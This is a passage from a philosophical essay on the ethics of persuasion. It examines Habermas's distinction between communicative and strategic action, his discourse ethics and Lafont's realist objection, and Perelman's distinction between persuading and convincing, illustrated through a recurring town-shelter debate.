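As a theory of meaning, Habermas's reply is weaker. A foreigner can understand the child without knowing whether the city tolerates begging, and if any conceivable duty will do as backing, it is hard to think of a request that could count against the theory. Habermas also says in a footnote to the 1986 essay that children first learn commands as simple ones reinforced by sanctions, and only later as commands with normative backing. If so, they understand something close to a threat before they understand authority, but we would expect the reverse if threats borrowed their meaning from authorised commands. His 1996 concession that a hearer may understand an utterance by knowing what the speaker could achieve with it was sounder.

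Karl-Otto Apel, whose work Habermas had taken as a starting point, thought that openly strategic speech was the real difficulty. A deceiver exploits sincere speech, but a robber can make an open threat without misleading anyone. Apel concluded that the priority of understanding could be shown only by examining what people have already accepted when they argue in earnest.

Both readings survive this objection. The robber wants only to succeed, and the cashier complies because of his gun, not because of any reason he offers. The objection does refute the larger claim that nobody can understand speech without grasping some claim to rightness. But a standard for persuasion doesn't need that claim, because someone who uses threats or money to get a vote isn't trying to persuade.

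### What a deceiver depends on

In the same year, the literary theorist Jonathan Culler and the philosopher Allen Wood objected to the argument that strategic speech is parasitic on speech aimed at understanding. They granted that a deceiver can't succeed unless people usually speak sincerely, but denied that this shows people speak in order to agree. Similarly, a bluff in poker works only because players who bet high usually hold good cards, but that doesn't mean players bet in order to tell each other what they hold.

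The phrase "reaching understanding" makes the step from comprehension to agreement look shorter than it is. It translates the German *Verständigung*, which Habermas used for the process of coming to an agreement, not just comprehension. The sociologist Jeffrey Alexander accused him of conflating the two. Habermas denied this and distinguished understanding an expression from reaching agreement by means of it. But he insisted that they are internally connected, because someone who didn't know that utterances serve to bring about agreement would have "utterly failed to grasp" what it is to understand an utterance.

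Habermas's later distinction between weak and strong communicative action counts against him here. In a town where everyone spoke like the shopkeeper, honestly announcing their beliefs and intentions but never trying to agree with anyone about what is right, a liar could still succeed because his neighbours would believe him. Deceit therefore needs truthful speech, as Culler and Wood allowed, but not speech that aims at agreement about norms.

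The hired canvasser, however, couldn't succeed in that town. He pretends to offer a reason that the resident could share, and nobody there would know what he was pretending to do. So a narrower version of the parasitism argument still holds. A speaker can fake moral argument only where people recognise sincere moral argument, and he benefits from the trust that honest arguers have earned.

Alexander also charged Habermas with smuggling his values in through his definitions. Habermas replied that he was reconstructing what speakers can't avoid presupposing, whatever their preferences. But he granted that he might have "deviously obtained through definitions" what he claimed to have found, and he told critics to concentrate on that possibility. Roman does, and he finds no argument that leads from the fact that people share a language to the thesis that understanding is its original use and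 its purpose. He suspects that Habermas read his own moral attachment to argument into language.

Judging by the essays, Roman is right about the missing step. The classification still holds, because we can tell a deceiver from an honest speaker, or a vote won by reasons from one won by a trick, without deciding which use of language came first. But the missing step weakens Habermas's answer to the munition maker. That answer still works while the munition maker pretends to be giving reasons. If he admits that he simply wants a war, nothing in the nature of language counts against him.

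### Shocking people into thought

Some of the effects that speakers try to produce in their hearers help those hearers think. James Bohman's *Emancipation and Rhetoric* (1988) defends this kind of speech on behalf of social critics, who often have to change beliefs that people have never examined. Bohman accepted the core of Skjei and Wood's argument, but he thought the distinction between illocution and perlocution could be saved along the lines Strawson had proposed. He argued that the two share some features, and he named an intermediate class, "communicative perlocutions". He hoped this would overcome a hostility to rhetoric that philosophers had inherited from Plato.

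Suppose a woman speaking for the shelter at a town meeting begins by setting out nineteen pairs of worn shoes along the edge of the platform. The shoes add no evidence, since everyone has already heard the number. She wants to shock people into thinking about the sleepers in the doorways, whom they have stopped noticing. By Habermas's 1981 definition, she is acting strategically, because she is trying to affect her audience in a way that goes beyond being understood and believed.

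That result is hard to accept. She could explain afterwards what she was doing and why, and few people in the hall would feel cheated. She couldn't have announced it beforehand, because people who expect a shock aren't shocked. Strawson's idea that some aims can't be declared therefore has to allow for timing. The useful question is whether the hearers would take back their response if they learned what the speaker had been trying to do.

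Habermas had moved in the same direction. He had reclassified perlocutions in 1988 and had also accepted that a speaker may use strategic means to help bring about agreement. Plot (2009), in *Communicative Action's Democratic Deficit*, nevertheless accuses him of reducing perlocution to manipulation. That criticism fits the 1981 chapter far better than the later essays.

Plot is more persuasive on the number of people involved. Habermas's standard case has one speaker and one hearer, but Plot borrows from the sociologist Georg Simmel the view that larger social groupings start from three. At the town meeting, the woman may spend ten minutes answering a councillor she has no hope of convincing, because two hundred other people are listening. If we look only at what she wants from the councillor, she seems to be using him. The coordination reading lets us treat the two relationships separately.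 She and the councillor reach no agreement, but the other listeners may come to accept her reasons, and she deceives nobody, because everyone in the hall knows how public debates work.

Bohman's objection defeats the 1981 form of the motive reading, which counted speakers as strategic if they wanted any further effect. A milder version survives if it condemns only aims that a speaker must hide to achieve. The coordination reading survives unchanged, but applying it requires looking at what happened after the shock. If people ask what the shelter will cost and the woman answers them, reasons can settle the matter. If the chairman calls the vote while half the hall is in tears, the shoes may have settled it, however honest her motives were.

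### Wanting to win as well as to agree

Most people who argue for something want to get it. The sociologist Johannes Berger objected that people can succeed in reaching an understanding and can also be considerate while pursuing success, and that the two aims are harder to separate than Habermas thought.

Habermas replied that everyone who acts has goals, and that communicative and strategic action differ in how one person's plans connect with another's. He also suggested that attitudes can form a hierarchy, so that aiming at success excludes aiming at understanding only on the same level. For example, merchants who bargain under civil law pursue their own interests within a legal framework they both accept. He called politicians' rhetoric a hybrid that one can't analyse point by point as concealed strategic action.

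This answer rules out the simple motive reading, which says that each speaker has one aim or the other. A reading based on how speakers rank their motives can replace it. The open canvasser wants votes and also wants people to agree with her for good reasons. We find out which matters more to her when a resident raises an objection she can't answer, and she would rather lose the vote than dodge the objection. Many sincere campaigners would hesitate at that point, so the difference between her and the hired canvasser is more often a matter of degree than the invented case suggests.

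Some ordinary dealings fit neither side of the distinction. Shiakides (2010), in *Practical Rationality with a Practical Intent*, argues that Habermas's concepts leave no room for people to pursue their own ends through one another communicatively. Much of family life, education and politics consists of that, and the theory classes it all as strategic action, contrary to Habermas's intentions. Suppose the resident asks a neighbour to mind her baby while she goes to vote, and offers to mind his next week. Neither deceives or bullies the other. Yet Habermas grouped rewards with penalties, and his category of weak communicative action covers the honesty of their exchange but not the bargain itself.

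Shiakides proposes a concept of "communicative negotiation" to fill the gap, and the coordination reading does need something like it, because a fair exchange can bring people's plans together through neither accepted reasons nor other pressure. Plot finds a similar mixture in democratic politics, where the strategic and communicative sides of action intertwine, parties shape opinion as well as represent it, and a provisional majority is enough to decide a question.

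James Johnson in 1991 and Joseph Heath in 2001 objected that strategic action also rests on shared norms. When the resident and her landlord haggle over next year's rent, each wants the better of the bargain and would exploit the other's impatience, but they still rely on common rules about what counts as an offer and when a deal is closed. Calculation alone might not get them to a figure. Several rents would suit both of them better than an empty flat, and what the landlord should demand depends on what he thinks she expects, which depends in turn on what she thinks he will demand. A customary increase can end this circle by giving them both the same figure to expect.

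If norms operate in both communicative and strategic action, their presence can't be what makes an interaction communicative. Habermas could accept this, since he acknowledged that strategic dealings require a good deal of mutual interpretation. When the sociologist Johannes Weiss objected that accepted claims bind people only given certain institutions and psychological dispositions, Habermas replied that this was his own view. He held that speakers draw on a background of habits and shared assumptions, which he called the lifeworld, and that without it they would seldom overcome the risk that listeners will reject what they say.

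The distinction then has to concern whatever is still open between the parties. The landlord and the tenant rely on the same lease law and customs whether they haggle or argue. When they haggle, the rent depends on which of them can more easily walk away. If they discuss what rent would be fair for a flat with damp walls, it depends on the reasons each can give for a figure. We can keep the coordination reading if we apply it only to the point at issue. We can also keep a ranking of motives, although we learn little from it about two people who haggle politely by rules that both respect.

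Heath also doubted that speech is what binds people. He held that social norms coordinate action, not the claims people raise in speaking. When the passenger puts out his cigarette, he is obeying a regulation that was in force before the flight attendant spoke. On this view, the warranty that Habermas attached to her words explains why the passenger believes the regulation exists, but not why he is bound by it. The regulation still differs from the fine, since he can ask what justifies the regulation but can only weigh up the fine. But the resident and the open canvasser disagree about beds for strangers and have no accepted rule on the matter to fall back on. The canvasser's words can therefore move the resident by reasons only through her readiness to answer for them.

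## Can Habermas justify the rules of argument without moral facts?

The resident who denies that a town owes strangers a bed is challenging a claim to rightness, so the open canvasser can't answer her with the count of sleepers. Nor can the canvasser cite a regulation, as the flight attendant could, because the resident disputes the norm that any such regulation would rest on. If they argue it out, they enter what Habermas called discourse, which is much narrower than speech or conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reasons people offer in a discourse are meant to convince everyone involved. The canvasser stops relying on her claim and treats it as a hypothesis. If it survives the argument, both can go back to acting on it.

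Habermas proposed rules of argument in "Discourse Ethics: Notes on a Program of Philosophical Justification" (1983). He wrote the essay against the moral sceptic, who thinks nobody can justify a moral judgement, and he wanted to use only premises that the sceptic must also accept.

### The rules of argument

Habermas arranged the rules on three levels. The first consists of logic and the consistent use of words. The second concerns argument as a common search for truth: speakers assert only what they believe, and when someone asks for their reasons, they either give them or explain why they won't. The third protects the argument from pressure and inequality, and here Habermas borrowed from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

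1. Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
2. Anyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may use pressure, inside the discussion or outside it, to stop a person from exercising these rights.

He offered these as examples and never gave a complete list. They are meant to exclude every influence on the discussion except what he called the "unforced force of the better argument".

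No town meeting satisfies these rules. The hall closes at ten, shy people keep quiet, and the man who sleeps in the doorway of the shoe shop doesn't know that the meeting is on. Habermas had earlier called a discussion that met such conditions an "ideal speech situation", and critics took him to be describing a utopia. In 1983 he explained that he meant an assumption people make when they argue in earnest, namely that their discussion comes close enough to these conditions for reasons to decide it. If they learn afterwards that the landlord promised his tenants lower rents for staying silent, they stop treating the result as a verdict on the shelter, and somebody asks to reopen the question. That request makes sense because the discussion fell further short of the rules than they had assumed.

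### Two principles and a small norm

Habermas also needed to say what a successful discourse would establish. Under his discourse principle (D), as worded in 1983, the only norms that can claim validity are those "that meet (or could meet) with the approval of all" as participants in a practical discourse, which is a discourse about what people should do. (D) does not explain how to find the norms that meet this condition, so Habermas added the universalisation principle (U). In its later, fuller wording, a norm is valid if and only if all concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for each individual's interests and value-orientations. The 1983 version of (U) also required them to prefer these consequences to those of the known alternatives.

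Suppose the open canvasser proposes this norm: "On freezing nights, a town gives a bed to anyone who has none." The resident objects that people would arrive from all over the county. Under (U), we assume that every town keeps the norm, so the next town would have a shelter too, and this worry shrinks. Her worry about the hostel across the river remains, because every town would have to choose between a new shelter and an existing service. Then the man from the shoe shop doorway says he wouldn't use the shelter, since such places turn away his dog. The canvasser amends her proposal. A town should find a bed for anyone who has none, with room for an animal, and should not take the money from its hostels.

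Everyone concerned must now be able to accept the results after looking at them from the others' positions, though they needn't all gain. Taxpayers lose a little money, the neighbours lose some quiet and the man gets a warm night. If the resident comes round only because a councillor promises to mend her road, she has made a bargain. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, distinguished agreement from this kind of contract, which each party enters from a self-centred point of view.

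The dog shows how (U) differs from its model, Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells a person to act only on a principle that he could will as a universal law. Someone can apply Kant's test alone and might never think of the dog. Thomas McCarthy insists in his introduction to *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (Habermas, 1990), which reprints the 1983 essay in English, that reasoning alone is no substitute for a real discussion. But the people who will sleep outdoors ten years from now can't join a discussion today, so Habermas allowed others to speak for them by imagining their position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that once he allows this, little separates his discussion from careful reflection by one person.

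Some objections to the shelter require a different sort of argument. A councillor who says "We've always been a town that looks after its own" appeals to a particular community's picture of itself. From the early 1990s, Habermas called questions about such self-understanding ethical and reserved "moral" for questions about what is equally in everyone's interest. He gave the moral answer priority. Hilary Putnam, McCarthy and others argued that he couldn't keep the two kinds of question apart, and the mention of value-orientations in (U) suggests they had a point.

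### Right, but not made right by a fact

Moore thought that "good" names a property, and Stevenson thought that it serves to influence people. Habermas thought both assumed that a sentence can be valid only by being true, and true only by matching a fact. Anyone who accepts this must either find moral facts or conclude that nobody can justify a moral statement. Habermas rejected the assumption. He held that rightness is analogous to truth because speakers justify both kinds of claim by defending them with reasons against objections, although norms, unlike facts about the world, depend on the people who live by them.

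Habermas sharpened the contrast between truth and rightness in "Rightness versus Truth" (1999). Until then, he had explained truth through argument as well, so that a true statement was one that people could go on defending in any context and for as long as anyone objected. He now kept this account only for rightness. Even after the best possible inquiry, everyone in a town might agree that nineteen people slept outdoors and still be wrong, because a twentieth had slept behind the church where nobody looked. But if everyone concerned would accept a norm under ideal conditions, having heard every objection, then on Habermas's view nothing else could make it wrong. Braga (2011), in *Habermas e a questão do realismo moral*, explains that this makes rightness a purely epistemic concept, reducing a norm's validity to its acceptability.

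This differs from the headcount that Stevenson ridiculed. An actual agreement can be mistaken because the people who reached it lacked information or excluded someone, and a vote of the whole town shows only what the town decided. Still, Stevenson's aristocrat could say that ideal agreement has no more to do with goodness than actual agreement does. To answer him, Habermas needed to show that the aristocrat already accepts the procedure whenever he argues.

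Habermas also had shorter arguments against emotivists. In the 1983 essay he started from P. F. Strawson's work on resentment. A person resents having their hand trodden on, but may stop resenting it after learning that the other person tripped. Habermas concluded that such feelings contain a judgement that the other person has broken a norm anybody could expect people to keep, and that reasons can show this judgement to be mistaken. Emotivists can accept most of this, since Stevenson agreed that a change of belief often changes an attitude.

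Habermas (2020), in *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts*, wrote that exchanging reasons for and against moral statements in politics would be pointless if nobody could justify such statements. That is too strong. Stevenson's two friends mentioned Garbo and Toscanini to change what the other wanted to do that evening, so their exchange had a point. But the emotivist can't easily preserve the point that people usually think a moral argument has. The resident and the canvasser believe that one of them may be wrong about what the town owes, and the emotivist has to either tell them that they are mistaken about their own conversation or give some other account of "wrong". Habermas takes their belief at face value, which counts in favour of his theory, though people do sometimes misunderstand what they are doing.

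### The contradiction in arguing against the rules

Habermas's main argument uses the idea of a performative contradiction. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* defines it as a conflict between what a speaker claims and something her act of claiming presupposes. The standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." Both halves could be true at once, but nobody can sincerely assert both, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it.

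The 1983 essay applies the test to argument. Habermas thought that a man who says he convinced someone by lying has used the wrong word and should have said he talked the other person into it. Similarly, people can't claim to have convinced themselves that a norm is justified if they first silenced some of those it affects. The hired canvasser would make the same mistake if he told the resident, "I convinced you by hiding why I chose that sentence."

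Suppose a man argues at the town meeting that only ratepayers should have a say. He wants his hearers to accept this because his reasons are good, so he must let them question it. If one of them points out that the man with the dog knows something about shelters that no ratepayer knows, the speaker can't reply that this doesn't matter and still claim to have the better argument, so he relies on the rules he is arguing against.

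Habermas claimed less for the test than Apel did. Apel held that it gives an ultimate justification for the norms of a minimal ethics, since nobody can argue against them without contradiction. Habermas thought it only identifies the rules people already rely on, and that philosophers may describe those rules wrongly. According to the philosopher Christoph Lumer, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas attempted Apel's stronger justification in his original manuscript and later dropped it.

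Even the weaker version may prove less than Habermas wanted. Uwe Steinhoff denies that people who argue presuppose so much. Two engineers discussing a bridge assume that each may object to what the other says. They don't assume that everyone alive may join in, and they don't contradict themselves by closing the office door. Habermas's later wording is less vulnerable to this objection, because it rules out excluding anybody "who could make a relevant contribution". If the engineers knew that a colleague had found a crack and they locked her out, they could hardly claim to have convinced themselves that the bridge was safe. On moral questions, the people affected by a norm nearly always have something relevant to say, namely what it would do to them.

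In this narrower form, the argument seems sound to me as far as it goes, but it mainly protects objections and only indirectly protects the people who make them. Albrecht Wellmer made this point in the 1980s, arguing that the obligations of rational argument concern arguments regardless of who makes them, whereas moral obligations concern people regardless of their arguments. If someone else has already told the council about the dog, the council may break no rule of argument by leaving the dog's owner outside in the cold. Habermas came close to conceding this when he said that the rules create duties within argument, which don't directly affect how people must treat each other elsewhere.

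### The sceptic who won't argue

A sceptic can avoid contradicting himself by refusing to argue, since he then never relies on the rules of argument.

Habermas replied in 1983 that a sceptic who leaves the argument still can't leave the way of life that arguments grow out of. The sceptic became the person he is among people who expected him to answer for what he said. Habermas thought that someone who tried to live by strategic action alone would become isolated and eventually destroy himself through mental illness or suicide.

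Habermas argues plausibly that nobody can live without any communicative action, but this gives the munition maker no reason to discuss the justice of the next war. He can refuse that discussion and still confide in his wife, keep his word to his partners and give strangers honest directions. He only wants to avoid honest speech where it would cost him money.

In the later text, Habermas assumed from the start that people want to settle their conflicts through communication, without violence or even compromise. He asked what they could build on once they no longer shared a religion or a tradition, and answered that they would still have the practice of arguing. He admitted that the structure of communication isn't enough to show that members of a particular community ought to move beyond their own values to a morality of equal respect for everyone. He also didn't claim that people who accept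 a moral argument will act on it, because moral reasons motivate only weakly and other motives are often stronger.

So Habermas justified the rules only for people who have already chosen to argue. That is disappointing as the foundation of a whole morality, but the limitation matters less for a standard of persuasion, which doesn't have to cover people who simply buy votes. The hired canvasser claims to be giving reasons, and the rules describe what the resident takes him to be doing. She can therefore object that he claims to be convincing her but doesn't meet the conditions for convincing anyone, and he can't dismiss this as her personal taste. Her objection shows that he didn't win her vote by argument, but not that winning it in some other way was wrong.

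### Does (U) follow from the rules?

Habermas sketched a derivation of a moral principle, (U), from the rules of argument and one further premise, a weak idea of what it is to justify a norm. In his account, everyone with something relevant to say may speak and has an equal chance to do so, so only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests can influence the result. Nobody deceives or coerces anyone, so only reasons can decide the result. A norm that everyone accepts under these conditions is therefore one whose consequences they can jointly accept without coercion, as (U) demands.

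The problem is in the second step. Suppose everyone in the hall, including the man with the dog, sincerely believes that God commands a town to house only its own people. They all speak freely, nobody lies, and they agree on a norm that excludes strangers. They have followed every rule of argument, but their reason for agreeing gives no weight to anyone's interests. (U) requires them to judge the norm by its effects on each person, and the rules of argument don't require that.

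Critics also called the derivation circular, because equal rights to speak already look like a moral ideal. Habermas replied that they are rights within argument and have no moral content. If he is right, the derivation is not circular, but it is harder to see how a moral principle could follow from them. If the rules of argument do contain equal respect for persons, the derivation may succeed, but it relies on a premise the sceptic never granted.

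Few philosophers believe that Habermas's derivation of (U) succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names one possible exception among his followers and critics, William Rehg. Seyla Benhabib argued as early as 1986 that (U) is redundant. She would keep (D) and support it openly with two moral premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. James Gordon Finlayson thinks that (U) is best understood as an inference to the best explanation, and that it depends on extra premises from Habermas's theory of modernisation, which explains how societies that lost a common religion came to justify their norms. Amy Allen objects that these premises treat European modernity as the more advanced stage of a learning process, and Gaon argues in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"* that Habermas can call his moral principle rational only by presupposing an abstract arguer without ties.

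Habermas made concessions over the years. In 1983 he tried to justify (U) and then inferred (D) from it. Later he began with (D), which he now applied to legal norms as well as moral ones, and introduced (U) as a proposal people might arrive at when looking for a way to satisfy (D). He also kept adding premises. The philosopher Matthias Kettner thinks that, with these changes, the original project of deriving the moral point of view from the conditions of successful communication disappeared.

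Habermas can therefore do without moral facts, but he still needs a moral premise. Benhabib's universal respect can be that premise without being a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks. A person who doubts that such facts exist can adopt it as a commitment, and Stevenson would say that people have only ever held moral principles in this way. But the hired canvasser's employer may not share the commitment, and the rules of argument won't oblige him to.

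### Lafont's realist challenge

Cristina Lafont, who largely admires Habermas's work, thinks he can't avoid moral realism so easily. Lafont (2002) noted that both Habermas and John Rawls understand their Kantian theories as constructivist, meaning that moral validity doesn't exist before the procedure that produces it. She thinks Habermas's own principles point toward realism instead. According to López de Lizaga (2008), she extends to morality the objections that defeated Habermas's earlier account of truth as ideal consensus.

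Her argument begins with what people in a practical discourse want to know, which by (U) is whether a norm is equally in everyone's interest. The answer doesn't seem to depend on what they say. Suppose the town agrees to open the shelter after a model discussion, and ten years later doctors find that the old heating has been slowly poisoning the people who sleep there. The arrangement was never equally good for everyone, so their agreement was misleading evidence about people's interests. Lafont concludes that people who argue about norms must assume that they have some interests in common, just as people who argue about the count must assume that a definite number slept outdoors. This assumption also bears on the premise that a moral question has one correct answer. In *Universalismo y pluralismo en la ética del discurso*, Lafont tries to reconcile that premise with the variety of ways of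 life in modern societies.

Habermas could say that ideal conditions would have included the doctors' findings. But then the participants in the ideal discussion reach the right result because they know the facts about everyone's interests, which is what Lafont maintains.

A better reply is that some interests take shape while people talk, although others, such as the interest in not being poisoned, exist whatever anybody says. The resident may arrive convinced that she wants a quiet street and discover, after listening to the man with the dog, that she mainly wants to walk home without being afraid. Habermas expected participants to revise their descriptions of themselves and of others in this way. There is also no obvious fact about how much quiet a warm night is worth. Until the neighbours and the sleepers have tried to see the matter from each other's side, there may be no right answer,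 and in that case their agreement helps to make the norm valid.

In 2020, Habermas connected this reply with persuasion. Lafont had distinguished justifying a policy from justifying it to the people who must live under it, using the example of a mother who knows better than her obstinate son. Habermas accepted the distinction for disputes about facts. A mother can be right that the ice is thin long before her son believes it. He doubted that the distinction holds for norms, because to see that something is morally right is to see that it is right "for all of us", and he thought this insight can't be separated from convincing one another.

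I think Lafont is right about the poisoned sleepers, but her point weakens Habermas's position less than she supposes. The harm bad air does to people is a fact about their health, which an emotivist can accept. It bears on right and wrong only for someone who already holds that norms should serve everyone's interests equally, and Habermas needed that moral premise anyway. Lafont would be a realist about moral facts if she also held that the correct balance between one person's quiet and another's warmth exists before anyone discusses it. The open canvasser could then know that the shelter is right before she rings the first bell, and would talk to the resident to pass that knowledge on. On Habermas's view, she can only have good grounds for expecting agreement, and the resident's objection may change what the right answer is.

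## How does Perelman separate persuading from convincing?

A speaker who argues for the night shelter on Habermas's terms expects that everyone concerned could agree with her, but she speaks to one resident on a doorstep or two hundred people in a hall. Chaïm Perelman based his distinction between persuading and convincing on this difference between the people a speaker is talking to and the people whose agreement she claims.

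Perelman started from a position close to the emotivists'. Gross and Dearin (2003), in *Chaim Perelman*, report that his first article, which he published at nineteen, stressed the futility of trying to settle disputes about values. He was a young Jewish lecturer in Brussels when Germany occupied Belgium, and he helped found a resistance committee that rescued thousands of Jews from deportation. The Nazis had made their values into public policy, and a philosophy that kept reason out of questions of value offered no argument against them. Before the war ended, he was working on a long analysis of the idea of justice.

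Perelman wrote his main book, *The New Rhetoric*, with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, whose share in it remains uncertain. It was published in French in 1958 and in English in 1969. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca (1969) disputed Descartes's view that only the self-evident is rational. Nobody deliberates about what is self-evident, so this view leaves every question that people argue about to instinct, suggestion or violence. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca proposed to study how speakers win or strengthen an audience's "adherence" to a view, meaning assent that can vary in intensity.

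### The audience whose assent a speaker claims

Earlier writers had often separated persuading from convincing by the part of the mind involved. Pascal assigned persuasion to the body, the imagination and feeling. When a man bolts his food although he knows it's bad for him, people who hold this view may say that his doctor has convinced him but not persuaded him. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca answered that the man may also be convinced that eating fast saves time. His two convictions would then conflict, and we wouldn't need a second faculty of the mind to explain what he does.

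Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguished persuading from convincing by audience. An argument is persuasive if the speaker claims that it holds only for a particular audience, and convincing if the speaker claims that it would win the assent of every rational being. Kant had made a similar distinction, but he accepted only proofs that compel assent, whereas they wanted to make room for reasons that are good without being compelling. As an example, they cited a preface in which the psychologist Édouard Claparède wrote that a Madame Antipoff had persuaded but not convinced him that he should publish. They took him to mean that her reasons had won him over, although he suspected that they might not win over everybody.

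A convincing argument, in this sense, needn't have a stronger effect than a persuasive one. A preacher might persuade his congregation to give away their savings with an argument he would never put to outsiders.

No speaker can address every rational being. Philosophers who claim to do so know that few people will ever read them, but they think anyone who understood their reasons would have to accept them. The agreement of this universal audience is therefore a matter "not of fact, but of right". Each speaker pictures the audience based on what she knows of other people, trying to rise above the disagreements she is aware of. The picture varies with the speaker and the period. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca thought we could learn from a history of such pictures what people at different times have regarded as real and true. A speaker at a town meeting in 1850 might have pictured reasonable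 people as men of property, and believed in good faith that he was addressing everyone.

Real people can stand in for the universal audience. A scientist writes for a few specialists but assumes that anybody with their training and information would reach the same conclusions. Someone who makes a moral judgement appeals to everyone who has reflected properly on such conduct. A single partner in a dialogue or a person deliberating alone can also represent the universal audience, as long as the speaker assumes that anyone else would agree too.

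### One case before two audiences

Suppose the open canvasser speaks to the local shopkeepers' association. She uses five premises:

1. On the coldest night of last winter, nineteen people slept outdoors in the town.
2. Several of them slept in shop doorways, and customers stayed away from those shops.
3. The shelter would stand a mile from the shops.
4. The shops would pay only a small part of its cost.
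5. Whatever brings customers back deserves a shopkeeper's vote.

All five premises may be true, and the shopkeepers may find them decisive. If she then has to make the case to everyone, she must drop the fifth, because it gives people without a shop no reason to agree, and the fourth, because other ratepayers would have to pay the rest of the cost. The third helped her case only because the sleepers would move near somebody else's home, and the families there would count that as an objection.

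The first two premises still count as facts, but the second, lost trade, is now a harm to some of the townspeople that she has to weigh against the quiet the shelter's neighbours would lose. The nineteen sleepers become her main reason, but that reason supports the shelter only if she adds a premise she never needed to give the shopkeepers, perhaps that a town ought to keep people from freezing if it can do so at a modest cost.

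The first speech is also risky in practice, because an opponent can read it aloud to the families near the site. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca warned that a mixed audience, such as a parliament, makes this easy. A rival can collect the arguments that an incautious speaker aimed at different groups and show that they conflict, or repeat them to people she didn't mean to hear them.

The premise she had to add is a value, which raises a difficulty for moral argument. In their classification, speakers claim everyone's agreement for facts, truths and presumptions, but values belong to a particular audience, "though it may be a large one". Read strictly, this would mean nobody can convince anyone of a moral conclusion, because every argument for one needs a value as a premise. Yet they also describe moral judgements as appeals to all reflecting people.

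The two statements are compatible if the first concerns how widely people actually agree on values and the second concerns what a speaker may claim for them. She can claim that any reasonable person would accept her premise about freezing people and still expect some to reject it. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca required her to admit that those who reject it aren't necessarily stupid or dishonest.

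### What works and what ought to work

The hired canvasser's employer ranked his sentences by the votes they won, which measures what Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca called an argument's effectiveness. For them, an argument is valid if it *ought* to gain an audience's assent, whether or not it does. They thought we always judge validity from the standpoint of another audience that we rank higher. The speech to the shopkeepers was effective with them, but the town as a whole is better placed to judge whether it was valid.

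Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca illustrated the distinction with a scene from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*. Jessica tells her husband Hugo that the politician Hoederer has just convinced him. Hugo denies it and adds that if it were true, he would have one more reason to kill Hoederer, because it would prove that Hoederer could convince others. Hugo doesn't want to give in, so he doubts the validity of arguments whose force he has felt. People who dismiss an opponent's case as "mere persuasion" may also be resisting arguments that have moved them.

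Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca explained how we tell a strong argument from a weak one with a "rule of justice", by which an argument that convinced people in one situation will seem convincing in a similar one. If the shopkeepers accept that the council should protect their trade from a harm they didn't cause, they can't easily reject the same argument when market traders use it against the shopkeepers' new car park.

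This rule makes people consistent, but a community can be consistently wrong. According to a comment in McMaster University course notes on the book, audiences sometimes accept bad arguments, and even the universal audience can, because the arguer who imagines it may be wrong about what is reasonable. Here, a valid argument is only one that a better audience would accept. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can accept this notion of validity, but critics of emotivism wanted a standard that the speaker doesn't construct herself.

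### Teachers and propagandists

The book also uses the audience to distinguish propaganda from education. It starts from a remark by Harold Lasswell, an American specialist on propaganda, that educators deal with matters their audience doesn't dispute. A Catholic priest is an educator when he teaches his doctrine to the children of his parish, but a propagandist when he teaches it to adults of another religion.

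Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca added that a community commissions the educator to speak for its values, so he starts with a trust that the propagandist has to earn. A teacher of very young children may affirm those values without debating them, because people can't discuss anything until they share some starting points. Speakers at funerals and national anniversaries similarly strengthen what their listeners already believe. On this view, the Free French wartime broadcasts from London were closer to education than to propaganda, since they voiced what many people in France already thought.

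"Propaganda" in this sense need not be a fault. The priest among adults of another faith may welcome all their objections, unlike the propagandists who worried Stevenson's critics. The opposite mistake is more serious, since drilling schoolchildren in a dictator's values would count as education if the community already held those values.

The notes from McMaster University call the distinction relativistic for this reason, and instead contrast impartial teaching, which includes the existing disagreements, with selecting material to support a conclusion fixed in advance. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca noticed that leaders who want more control over people's thinking hold more educational meetings, sometimes force people to attend, and censor their opponents to keep them from finding an audience. These leaders create the lack of controversy themselves, so it isn't evidence that they are educating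 anyone.

### Argument in place of force

A speaker who argues has given up relying on force alone. According to Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, she shows that she values the hearer's assent and appeals to his free judgement instead of treating him as an object. She has to look at the matter from his side, and she can put her beliefs into effect only as far as he agrees.

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca reply to the cynic who says that argument is all pretence, because the speaker can force people to listen or the audience merely goes through the motions. They argue that if argument never persuaded anyone, it would be hard to explain why people use it. This resembles Habermas's point that a deceiver depends on sincere speakers, and it has a similar limit, since it shows only that some arguments are genuine.

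Unlike Habermas, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca didn't try to show that speaking commits a person to arguing fairly. The Italian philosopher Guido Calogero had proposed a duty of dialogue, under which we may try to convert others only if we listen to them as willingly as we want them to listen to us. They called this duty an ideal that very few people pursue and denied that it was a necessary truth. Most people think that some questions don't deserve discussion. Aristotle held that anyone who is puzzled about whether to love his parents needs punishment, not argument. Communities also have to stop arguing and act, although they often provide a way to reopen a question, such as a court of appeal or a second chamber of parliament.

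Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca have no proof to offer the munition maker who refuses to discuss the next war. They lose little by not attempting one, since the proof Habermas attempted applies only to people who have already chosen to argue.

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca were interested in people who expect too much of argument. A fanatic holds a disputed view that he can't prove and refuses to let anyone discuss it. A sceptic refuses to accept any view without a proof that leaves him no choice. Both think a good argument must compel agreement, so both are inclined to let violence settle disputes. Someone who understands argument makes a choice that reasons support but don't force, and takes responsibility for it. Gross and Dearin regard this connection between argument and freedom as the most significant idea in *The New Rhetoric*.

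### An empty ideal or the speaker's prejudice

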